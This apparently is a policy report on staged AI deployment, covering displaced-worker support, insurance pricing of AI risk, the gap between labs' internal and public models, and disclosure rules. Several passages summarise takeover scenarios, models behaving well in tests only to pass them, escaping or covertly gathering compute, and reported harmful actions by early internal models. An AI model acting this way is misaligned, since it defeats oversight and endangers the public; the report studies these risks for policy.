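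Changes in what students study take longer to affect the labour market. In the United States, the first students who could choose a four-year degree with ChatGPT in mind started in autumn 2023 and will mostly graduate in 2027. Some students who were already enrolled changed subject, but a typical graduate of June 2026 started college before ChatGPT came out. Even a staged release lasting a year would cover only a quarter of a four-year degree.

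Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US government programme, offered retraining and payments to workers displaced by trade. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) recounts how Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. It now serves only workers approved before then.

The scheme's earlier history shows that a long warning helps a government little if its programme doesn't work. Congress created the scheme in 1962, about four decades before the surge in Chinese imports. In its first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications, because the law required strict proof that trade agreements had caused the job losses and officials interpreted it even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration took a harder line,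 and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years.

The surge in Chinese imports in the early 2000s eliminated as many as two million jobs in the United States. Between 2004 and 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers displaced by trade, covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Service workers could not apply until 2009.

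Researchers disagree about how much the programme helped participants. In 2012, the research company Mathematica calculated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, largely because people earned less while they trained. But Mathematica followed them for only four years, during a deep recession. The economist Benjamin Hyman used 20 years of data and compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones. These two groups are more alike than participants and non-participants are. Hyman found that retraining raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, at a cost of about $10,000 in lost income during the training.

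The programme also offered workers over 50 wage insurance, which made up part of the difference when they took a new job at lower pay. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought in more revenue than it cost. The better studies therefore suggest that the help was worth having, but that most displaced workers never got it.

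In The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, argues that governments should make workers and places more resilient before a shock, because help afterwards comes too late. He points out that the best-educated workers in the industries hit by Chinese imports suffered no lasting loss of earnings, while the lowest-paid third did. Places with many graduates, such as Raleigh and San Jose, also recovered well. He concludes that people who expect every shock to do as much damage as Chinese imports did are too pessimistic about AI.

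Dominski and colleagues found the clearest decline among young people without degrees in office and customer service jobs. These workers more closely resemble those who adapted badly to Chinese imports, though they are younger and probably live in more varied places. The better adjustment of highly educated workers is therefore less reassuring than it would be if AI mainly affected that group.

A new programme on the model of Trade Adjustment Assistance would miss most of these people. Many were never hired, so they have no job loss to claim for, and they are decades too young for the wage insurance. Those who did lose a job would have to prove that AI was the cause, and economists with millions of payroll records can't yet agree on whether AI is causing job losses. Leibenluft and Ozimek both favour broad support for displaced workers, regardless of why they lost their jobs. A government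 could set up such support, and extend it to people looking for a first job, before knowing what the next model can do.

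## Whether insurers can price risks that arrive in stages

A private insurer has to set its price in advance and pay claims out of what it has collected, whereas taxpayers cover the shortfall if a government's support for displaced workers costs more than expected. Supporters of staged deployment argue that releasing a model to a few customers first makes pricing easier, because insurers can learn from those customers' losses what cover should cost before everyone else needs it.

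### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer first estimates the share of policyholders who will claim in a year (frequency) and the average cost of a claim (severity). Multiplying them gives the expected loss. The insurer then adds its expenses and a margin for years that are worse than expected. The margin depends on how likely policyholders are to claim at the same time and how unsure the insurer is of its estimates.

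Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies buy cover against mistakes by an AI agent. Each has a 2% chance of a claim in any year, and the average claim costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 per policy. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer expects 20 claims a year, and more than 31 in only about one year in a hundred. To pay 31 claims, it needs $5.5 million on top of the expected losses. If investors want a 10% annual return for putting that money at risk, this adds $550 to the price of each policy.

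Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model. Each still has about a 2% chance of a claim, but half of that risk comes from a 1% chance that the model fails for everyone at once. The expected loss is still about $10,000 per policy, but a bad year brings 1,000 claims and costs $500 million. To cover that, the insurer needs an extra $490 million, which raises the margin to $49,000 per policy. Before expenses, the premium rises from $10,550 to $59,000.

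A wrong estimate also affects every policy. If the true frequency is 4%, the insurer has charged all 1,000 companies too little, and selling more policies at the same price increases the loss. Claims data can reduce this uncertainty, so staging might help.

But a small first stage produces very little data about rare, expensive mistakes, and much more about frequent, cheap ones. If a lab gives the agent to 50 companies for six months, an insurer covering all of them should expect half a claim and will probably see none. Six months without a claim would let the insurer rule out only claim rates above about 11% a year, more than five times the true rate.

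### When old claims lose their value

An insurer with only a little data of its own combines it with an outside estimate, such as the cost of similar cyber claims. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, use a credibility formula to decide how much weight their own data deserves:

*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

new estimate = *Z* · (own data) + (1 − *Z*) · (outside estimate).

Here *n* is the number of periods of data, and *k* is the number of periods the insurer needs before it gives its own data half the weight. *k* is larger when claims are rare or vary a lot in size, because one period is then a poor guide to the next.

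If *k* is four half-year periods, the insurer gives its own data a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 20% after one period and 4/(4 + 4) = 50% after four. Now suppose that a new generation of models arrives every half-year and makes different mistakes, halving the value of all older data. The most recent period then counts as 1, the one before it as 1/2, the one before that as 1/4, and so on. The total, *n*, stays below 2 however long the insurer waits, so *Z* stays below 2/(2 + 4), or one third.

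| Half-years of claims data | *Z* if old data keeps its value | *Z* if each generation halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 50% | 32% |
| 8 | 67% | 33% |

If the outside estimate is $10,000 per policy but the insurer's own claims stay at $20,000, then after four years the insurer would estimate $16,700 in the first case and $13,300 in the second. In the second case, it would be collecting about two thirds of what it pays out. A real insurer would before long either discard the outside estimate or stop selling the cover.

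The example suggests that the time between model generations matters more to insurers than the length of each preview. If a generation lasted two years instead of six months, *Z* would eventually fluctuate between 50% and 67%. But if a lab gives each model a three-month preview and still releases a new generation every six months, *Z* stays below one third. The preview may even leave insurers with less data, because fewer customers use each model before the next one replaces it.

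Halving is an assumption, and some knowledge lasts longer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that insurers already know what a copyright lawsuit costs and can test a live AI system quite cheaply. They have also priced dangerous technology with very little data before. By the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. But reactors did not change fundamentally every six months, and Trout accepts that past losses may not predict future losses when a technology evolves as fast as AI.

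### Covered, excluded or silent

In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read the policy forms that insurers had filed with US regulators. They sorted insurers into three groups, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026). One group explicitly covers AI losses. Munich Re, for example, insures companies that build or use AI against underperformance, invented answers, bias and privacy violations. Another group excludes AI. The broadest exclusion RAND describes, from the insurer Berkley, also applies to what a company says about its AI, so an executive would have no cover if shareholders sued them for exaggerating the company's AI abilities.

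The third and largest group has taken no position. Its policies create silent exposure, meaning the insurer may have to pay for AI losses that the policy neither names nor excludes. A customer with a claim can reasonably hope for payment, but the outcome depends on wording that was written without AI in mind. RAND inferred the size of this group by elimination, because insurers don't file anything when they take no position.

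*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is compatible with RAND's finding that most insurers are silent, although it reports cover more often than silence. It compares 55 AI threats, such as deepfake fraud or poisoned training data, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Leung and colleagues could classify 461 of the 1,430 combinations from public material. Of these, 52.7% were cover, 27.5% silent and 19.7% exclusions. But 14 of the 26 entries are products or add-ons that cover AI, many of them from small specialist firms, and each counts as much as the whole market for standard cyber policies. Leung and colleagues also recorded what insurers advertise, not what they would pay, and they call the 52.7% figure an upper bound.

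Leung and colleagues also report a comparison of the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, though it had caused no recorded incident. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. So far, what insurers cover doesn't seem to match the recorded incidents. None of the AI products has a published loss history, which outsiders would need to check its prices.

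*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are moving towards excluding AI losses. It cites an April 2026 press report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions, and says that more than 60 insurers filed requests during the year. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS argues that banning insurance for an activity would, for many businesses, nearly amount to banning the activity.

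"Retreat" may be too strong a word so far, because insurers may never use an approved exclusion. The standard generative AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026 come from a company whose forms appear in over 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted them. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the worries to prove exaggerated. They note that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of explicit cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. CSIS draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, because cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

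According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), warns that a severe AI event could cause around $100 billion in direct losses and that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. A $100 billion loss would be about six times the annual American cyber insurance business, but the figure is a scenario, not a forecast. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it stands to gain if companies worry about gaps in their existing policies.

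Silent exposure weakens the case for staging as a way to help insurers. An insurer that sells explicit AI cover can stage its own risk, whatever the labs do, by starting with a low limit and raising it as claims come in. The specialist Armilla launched its AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised the limit to $25 million nine months later. An insurer with silent exposure may already cover AI losses up to the full limits of its old policies, without having chosen to. Its staff may also record AI claims as data breaches or professional mistakes. The insurer would then pay for the early losses of a staged release without getting much usable data from them.

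### Cyber prices after Mythos Preview

Cyber insurance is a test of whether insurers use the time that staged deployment gives them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave insurers public notice that finding flaws in their clients' software was about to become much cheaper. Insurers that expected more attacks could have begun charging more.

The broker Marsh tracks how prices change when its clients renew their policies. In the last quarter of 2025, cyber prices fell 7% worldwide and 3% in the United States, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026, which ended a week before Anthropic's announcement, S&P Global reported that American prices were close to flat and British prices were down 7%. In the third quarter, prices fell 4% worldwide, the 13th fall in a row, and were flat in the United States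 (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*).

Prices kept falling in the six months after the announcement, though more slowly. In the United States, most of the slowdown came before Mythos Preview. In September, Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, gave a more ordinary reason to expect the fall to end: insurers were paying out a growing share of their premiums in claims. In October, Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, contrasted the falling prices with warnings about Mythos from Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorganChase. Dimon's bank was one of the first organisations to get the model, so he had unusually good access to it.

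One explanation is that insurers had more capital than they could easily use. Marsh's price index for all kinds of business insurance fell by 6% in the second quarter and 5% in the third, as new competitors entered the market and a mild hurricane season left insurers with good results. Cyber prices fell slightly less than this average, while the price of property cover, which has little to do with AI, fell by 10% in the third quarter. But insurers still raised prices where claims were already costing them money. Casualty cover, which pays for harm to other people, became 1% more expensive in the third quarter because of lawsuits and large settlements in the United States.

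For AI there were few such claims. In the databases RAND examined, 599 of 713 incidents involving generative AI concerned misinformation and deepfakes, and 150 of 249 lawsuits concerned copyright or how developers had trained their models. Companies that only use AI, the typical customers for business insurance, barely appear in either. These databases would miss many AI-assisted attacks, though, because a hospital hit by ransomware makes the same claim whether or not the attacker used AI to break in.

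Annual contracts delay the effect of news on total premiums, since a company that renewed its policy in January 2026 kept that price until January 2027. But they don't delay the index in the same way, because it measures new prices at each renewal, and companies that renewed in July or August could have faced higher prices because of Mythos. Some buyers also obtained agreements for longer than a year, which insurers would probably not have offered if they expected a surge in attacks.

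Some insurers did not believe the warnings. The insurance chief executive Jim Williamson said in June that the media "tends to blow this stuff up", as Sclafane reported, and argued that defenders had more advantages than attackers. He may have been right, as Anthropic had given the model to defenders first. An insurer that expected this to work had no reason to raise its prices.

Surplus capital and the lack of claims probably account for most of what happened, because they also explain why casualty prices moved differently. But the index can't show whether insurers ignored the risk or correctly expected the staged release to contain it. It also measures only price. Marsh reported that by the third quarter, underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and on what terms, were closely examining cyber risks linked to AI. According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured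 questions about how a client governs its AI before offering cover. In June, the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven kinds of policy. Insurers seem to have used the time to change their questions and policy wording before changing prices, though many of these changes began before Mythos Preview and may be unrelated to it.

### Many policyholders, one model

An insurer can't learn from a long first stage what happens when thousands of clients depend on the same model and it fails. A year of small, independent claims from 50 early users provides almost no evidence about losses that occur all at once. Leung and colleagues consider these simultaneous losses the one truly new problem in insuring AI, and they found no product on the market that covers an insurer's combined losses from such a failure. The danger grows with each stage because wider access adds policyholders who could all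 claim on the same day.

Leung and colleagues also list a non-technical cause of failure, a regulator's decision to take a model off the market. The US government's directive of June 2026 cut off every Fable 5 customer at once. If a thousand of them had held insurance against the loss of a key supplier, their insurers could have received a thousand claims from a single cause. RAND adds legal shock, in which a court rules a practice unlawful after many companies have adopted it. The ruling may come years after the last stage of a release.

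Staging can reduce one kind of shared failure. If a lab sends each update to a tenth of its customers first, a fault that appears before the next batch gets the update will hit only that tenth. In the earlier example, a failure of the shared model would then cause 100 simultaneous claims instead of 1,000, and the premium before expenses would fall from $59,000 to about $10,500. Staging gives no protection against a security weakness that nobody notices for a year, or against a government order that covers every version.

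Insurers and their customers have other remedies for the remaining risk. A company can keep a second model from a different lab ready, which helps only if that model can take over the work. Insurers could sell part of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds need a trigger that everyone can observe, such as a wind speed, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. For losses that no private insurer could bear, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop. Leung and colleagues think the backstop would come last, because no large AI loss has yet forced Congress to act.

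### Whether premiums affect release decisions

In principle, insurance could directly influence a lab's release schedule. If a lab's premium rose with its number of users, the lab would pay more each time it widened access, and it could lower the premium by showing that the previous stage had gone well. Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that even crude premiums based on a company's size and the scale of its deployment would discourage excessive risk. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, legal scholars whom Trout quotes, doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety in a way that makes companies more careful. Insurance can also lead a company to take more risks, since the insurer will pay for part of the damage.

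Nothing in the labs' published reasons for staging releases, such as the danger of misuse and the needs of defenders, suggests that insurance premiums influenced them. Premiums may have been a private consideration, but this is unlikely because the labs buy so little insurance. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion, five times that amount, out of its own funds. When a lab expects to bear most of a large loss itself, a discount on the small insured part gives it little reason to delay a release. Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), which would remove the outside insurer.

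Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would pay according to its activity and safety record, and no single company would control the board. Because the members would pay for one another's accidents, they would have a financial reason to object if one of them widened access too fast.

Insurers might also influence labs through the labs' customers. If a bank had to pay more for insurance during the first six months after adopting a new model, it might wait to adopt one, and the lab would lose some of the benefit of releasing early. Insurers can rarely charge this way now because they can't see which models their clients use or for what. Laws that require labs to disclose incidents could provide some of the missing information, but the bank would still need to tell its insurer which model it was using.

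## The gap between models inside labs and models the public can use

The internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or in months, between the best model a lab uses internally and the best one the public can use. Delaying a public release widens the gap if the lab keeps using the model internally. An insurer can buy access to a bank's AI model to test how it behaves, but nobody outside a lab can do this with a model that only the lab's staff use.

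During the delay, people outside the lab depend on what it publishes, which can be a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, runs to more than 240 pages. It was Anthropic's first system card for a model it was not making generally available. It describes things that ordinary users would rarely see, such as harmful actions that early versions took while staff were using them.

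But a report covers only what its writers thought to ask. A payroll clerk can learn whether a model could do the job by trying it on last month's payslips, but not by reading its score on a programming test. Users also find faults that nobody was looking for, such as GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, and they can check claims about a model for themselves. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that once a lab sells a model, outsiders learn about it from user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A model used only inside the lab produces none of this information. Delaying a release to protect the public can therefore leave people knowing less about the most capable AI in use.

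### The case against delaying only the public release

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built an argument on this problem in late June 2026. Its post *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that nobody delay a public release without also slowing the lab's development and internal use of AI. The post is mainly about two dangers: AI seizing power for goals that no human has, and AI seizing power on behalf of one person or a small group. The argument needs four premises:

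1. The decisive risk arises when a model takes over the work of building its successor.
2. A safety check on the later public release of a model able to take over would probably fail.
3. Delaying public release alone widens the internal-public gap.
4. A wide gap leaves society uninformed and concentrates power.

To illustrate the first premise, suppose a model that does AI research by itself has picked up a goal its makers never intended. It writes the training code and prepares the data for the next model, which may end up with the same goal and more ability to pursue it. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December, so a safety test in 2030, when one of its descendants kills off humanity, would come far too late.

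The second premise is a reply to people who hope to stop such a system just before release. The system might behave well in tests just to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back. Competing companies or countries might find its abilities too useful to give up. It might also escape, or someone might steal it.

On the fourth premise, the post points out that in *AI 2027* only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, while the public uses models that are months behind, so nobody else can react in time. The public also misses out on potentially helpful applications, such as tools for safety research or coordination between institutions.

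The first premise has outside support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that employees can misuse a model before its release and that tests timed for the release date do little about theft. The think tank IAPS writes in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models may be well ahead of public ones, which makes them a prime target for theft. If someone steals a model while the gap is wide, most defenders will have to defend against it with an older one.

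It is less clear how soon models will build their successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, judged the model well below the company's own engineers at AI research and development. Two months later, Anthropic reported signs that its models' ability to automate this work was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

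The post concedes that delaying the first models that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because a public release also teaches society about the risks and equips more defenders. The post predicts that delay will do harm in the long term, assuming that the worst weapons will come from technologies that future superintelligences invent. In that case, handling the whole transition well matters more than any particular defence.

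The post describes a strategy under which long delays might be best for preventing misuse. Labs would never release a model more capable than those already public, and defenders would always keep a large lead. But this would cost the labs a lot of money, and if they stopped holding back, the capability of public models would jump suddenly.

The post also concedes that a public model speeds up rivals, which brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leading lab's advantage, and calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. It accepts that delaying releases could be a first step towards slowing internal use or development, and asks people who support delay for that reason to acknowledge it. It is "far from confident" that the policies it criticises do more harm than good.

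### Would an earlier release change anything inside the lab?

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in February 2026, its staff could still have used the model to help build the next one. An earlier release reduces the danger described in the first premise only if the people it informs act on what they learn, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise.

The post holds that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, but the record is mixed. ChatGPT supports the claim, since European lawmakers took general-purpose AI far more seriously after its launch than during the gradual release of GPT-3. Mythos Preview counts against it, because the White House responded with an executive order even though the public couldn't use the model. The claim seems too strong for officials and software security, though a translator or a school leaver learns very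 little from a limited release to security teams.

Safeguards on the public version can also hide the ability that matters most to the argument, which is how well a model could build its own successor. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers that detect work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. When one triggers, an older Opus model answers instead. The post mentions these safeguards as a way to avoid speeding up rivals, but they also prevent the public from seeing this ability. Anthropic expects the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI research, so outsiders can still learn something from related tasks.

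The post's guess is that public release looks good on most people's values, unless they focus narrowly on misuse over weeks or months. But limited release has shown results over that period, such as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox. People who doubt that AI will soon automate AI research have good reason to give those repairs more weight than a few months of public ignorance, while those who expect automated research within a year or two have reason to give the ignorance more weight.

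### Measuring the gap

To measure the gap in months, an outsider needs to know when a lab began using a model and when the public got an equally good one. Labs announce public releases but rarely publish when they began using a model internally.

| Model | Internal use | Limited release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Start unknown | Unknown | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Start unknown | Unknown | 24 November 2025 |
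| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None in full |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Start unknown | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5), offline 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Start unknown | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | By 15 July 2026 | None | None planned as of August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Start unknown; the model existed by 14 August 2026 | Unknown | 3 September 2026 |

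The gap is best documented for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was worried enough about the model that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before giving an early version to staff widely. Selected partners got the model 42 days after staff did, and the public got the restricted Fable 5 after 105 days.

Some earlier gaps were at least as long. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few cases on record. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and finished Voice Engine, a tool that imitates voices, more than a year before making it available outside the company. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

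The gap in capability can grow even if the delay in months stays the same, and regulators who track only the delay would miss this. If a lab produces a new generation of models every six months, a delay of three and a half months leaves the public about 0.6 generations behind. If AI helps the lab work twice as fast, the same delay leaves the public about 1.2 generations behind.

Model 2 shows how hard it is to measure capability directly. Anthropic disclosed the model on 14 August 2026, in a risk report covering events up to 15 July. Staff were using it heavily for coding, autonomous agent tasks and data generation. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so this gap did not come from delaying a planned product.

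In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's figures. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or about one month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The gap may be widest in the work that the AI Futures argument is about. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, more than Mythos 5, so small differences on it may mean little. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

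Unless labs disclose what their internal models can do, outsiders have to guess. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimated that the best public models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person slightly over an hour, and that the best internal models could probably do better. Anyone who pays for access can check the estimate for public models, but outsiders can't check the one for internal models.

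Outsiders also cannot learn how a lab's internal models behave unless the lab chooses to tell them. In August, a member of Congress asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment meant to confine it. According to a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar (2026), Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

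### Why labs might keep their best models

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, expected internal-only use to become more common. AI researchers are among a lab's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. If the first lab to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, it also has a reason to keep rivals from getting the model or learning about it.

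Internal models may also have fewer restrictions. Labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which obey any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs. Customers and the press push a lab to make its products safe, but that pressure is weaker for tools they never see.

Stix and colleagues worry most about two outcomes. In one, a model that secretly pursues its own goals could gather computing power and influence later models while helping with research. In the other, a company could become so powerful through rapid internal progress that it threatened democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. They recommend that labs test for hidden goals before internal use, restrict which staff can use a model and for what, and set up bodies to supervise that use. They also want labs to share information about internal models with governments and to plan jointly for emergencies.

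These incentives are plausible, but in April 2025 there was little evidence about how labs would respond to them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on whether labs would publicly deploy models that could considerably speed up AI research. Ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend, for instance on the company or on government intervention.

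The abstract gives a higher number, 17 of all 25, for a looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly keep such systems for their own use.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a public model would help competitors. The shortage of computing power came up in ten interviews. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If that is right, delaying a release could speed up internal development, because the lab could use its chips for research instead of serving customers.

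On the other side, interviewees in ten interviews mentioned the need for money. A startup founder said that labs must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Others expected governments to step in, or thought customers would find valuable uses in fields the lab knows nothing about.

The interviews can't show what researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The main counts also depend on how an AI model categorized the transcripts. Still, the six people who expected a mixed outcome have come closest to describing what Anthropic did in 2026. It sold Fable 5 but restricted the model's help with frontier AI development, and it kept Model 2 for itself.

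### Laws written for products on sale

Most product laws apply when a company puts something on the market. Kwon and Casper examined three enacted frameworks and one bill, and found that all four give regulators only a partial view of models that stay inside a lab.

| Framework | How it treats internal use | What officials learn about a model that stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covers a model put into service for the lab's "own use" | A high-level account of safety processes, and serious incidents |
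| California's SB 53 | Requires a review of risk assessments before "extensive" internal use, without defining the term | Confidential quarterly risk summaries, and incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same summaries, and incidents within 72 hours |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Imposes duties, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the developer's custody | Code, data and weights on request |

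The federal bill's power to request code and weights is the broadest as written, but officials have to know which company to ask. If a company hasn't released a model, they may not know it exists. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, though the register doesn't list their internal models.

Internal models also have no release date at which a law could require an inspection. A lab might assess a model in January and then train it on new company data every day in February. By March it could be considerably more capable, even though no single day's change was large enough to report. California and New York require summaries every quarter, but the company decides which changes count as substantial, and regulators can't verify the summaries independently.

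*Beware delaying public deployment* lists the California and New York laws among measures that might widen the gap, because a developer has to publish a safety report before releasing a model. It doesn't mention the laws' rules on internal use, which give officials some information they would otherwise lack. The post's criticism applies better to liability for harm, because a lab that pays for damage done by its customers, but causes little direct damage through its own research, has a reason to delay only the public release.

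Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could apply the rules based on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work. This would target the risk well, but officials would depend on the company's own description. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might catch a harmless model that translates documents all day and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

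### Staff first, public first, or both at once

A lab can give a finished model to its own researchers first, to the public first, or to both on the same day.

| Order | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Internal first | Staff can find faults before customers or criminals have access | The model may help to build its successor before outsiders understand it |
| Public first | Society can study the model before it helps to build another | Criminals and rivals get it early, and the lab loses months of internal use |
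| Simultaneous | No gap opens for a model that the lab intends to sell | The lab has a reason to rush the release or to call its internal use testing |

Labs generally release models internally first, and Mythos Preview shows how this can reveal problems that an earlier review did not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours appeared only during monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. But by then Anthropic's staff were already relying on the model for important work and giving it more freedom than its predecessors, often with less human involvement.

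The AI Futures Project prefers the opposite order for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, with labs releasing such a model to the public before using it for that research. Staff would still test the model but wouldn't use it to help build the next one. If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had needed until 9 June to prepare safeguards, its researchers couldn't have used the model for AI research for 15 weeks. Releasing it in February without the safeguards would have given attackers a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The project still thinks an early release would have been best, because it doubts that Mythos posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, though that doesn't rule out serious damage on a smaller scale.

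Public-first release would also let rivals use the model to build their next systems while its developer waited. Safeguards like those on Fable 5 would reduce this advantage.

Simultaneous release avoids both that problem and the long wait. It gives the lab a strong reason to finish its safeguards quickly, but also a reason to declare them finished too early, because each day of delay holds up its own research as well as its sales. It does not affect a model such as Model 2, which the lab never meant to sell, unless the rule bans all research use of unreleased models.

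A lab could instead divide internal use by task. Staff might first use a new model for translation or customer support, where mistakes are easier to contain, while the public gets access in stages. The lab would let the model write training code or prepare data for its successor only later. Anthropic has slowed part of its development in a similar way. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused training of unreleased models in its riskier practice environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Most of that training has since resumed, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand.

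## Making labs' release decisions open to inspection

Anthropic chose which training environments to keep closed, and outsiders know about the choice because the company published a post on it. Labs also control most of what outsiders learn about their release decisions. A release decision is transparent if people outside the lab can find out

1. what the lab decided,
2. who decided it,
3. what evidence they had,
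4. what rule they applied, and
5. what would have changed the decision.

The fifth test is the hardest to pass. Suppose a lab announces that its safety committee approved a model because evaluations showed that the risk of misuse was acceptable under the lab's published policy. This announcement passes the first four tests. But if the committee would have approved the model whatever the evaluations showed, they had no effect on the decision. Outsiders can rule this out only if they know which results would have stopped the release, preferably because the lab wrote them down beforehand.

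### The five tests applied to Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for some Glasswing partners | Public release with extra safeguards |
| Who | Anthropic, which describes its review before internal use | OpenAI's leadership, with an advisory group and a board committee |
| Evidence | System card in June, redacted risk report in August | Capability assessment two days before release, and a safety overview |
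| Rule | Responsible Scaling Policy, with two thresholds updated by August | Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was rewriting in August |
| What would have changed it | Unclear, because the tests might have missed a higher risk | Safeguards that failed to "sufficiently minimize" the risks |

Anthropic set out its evidence most fully in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, 66 days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic divides the part on misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its developer didn't intend, into eight numbered claims, so critics can identify the one they reject.

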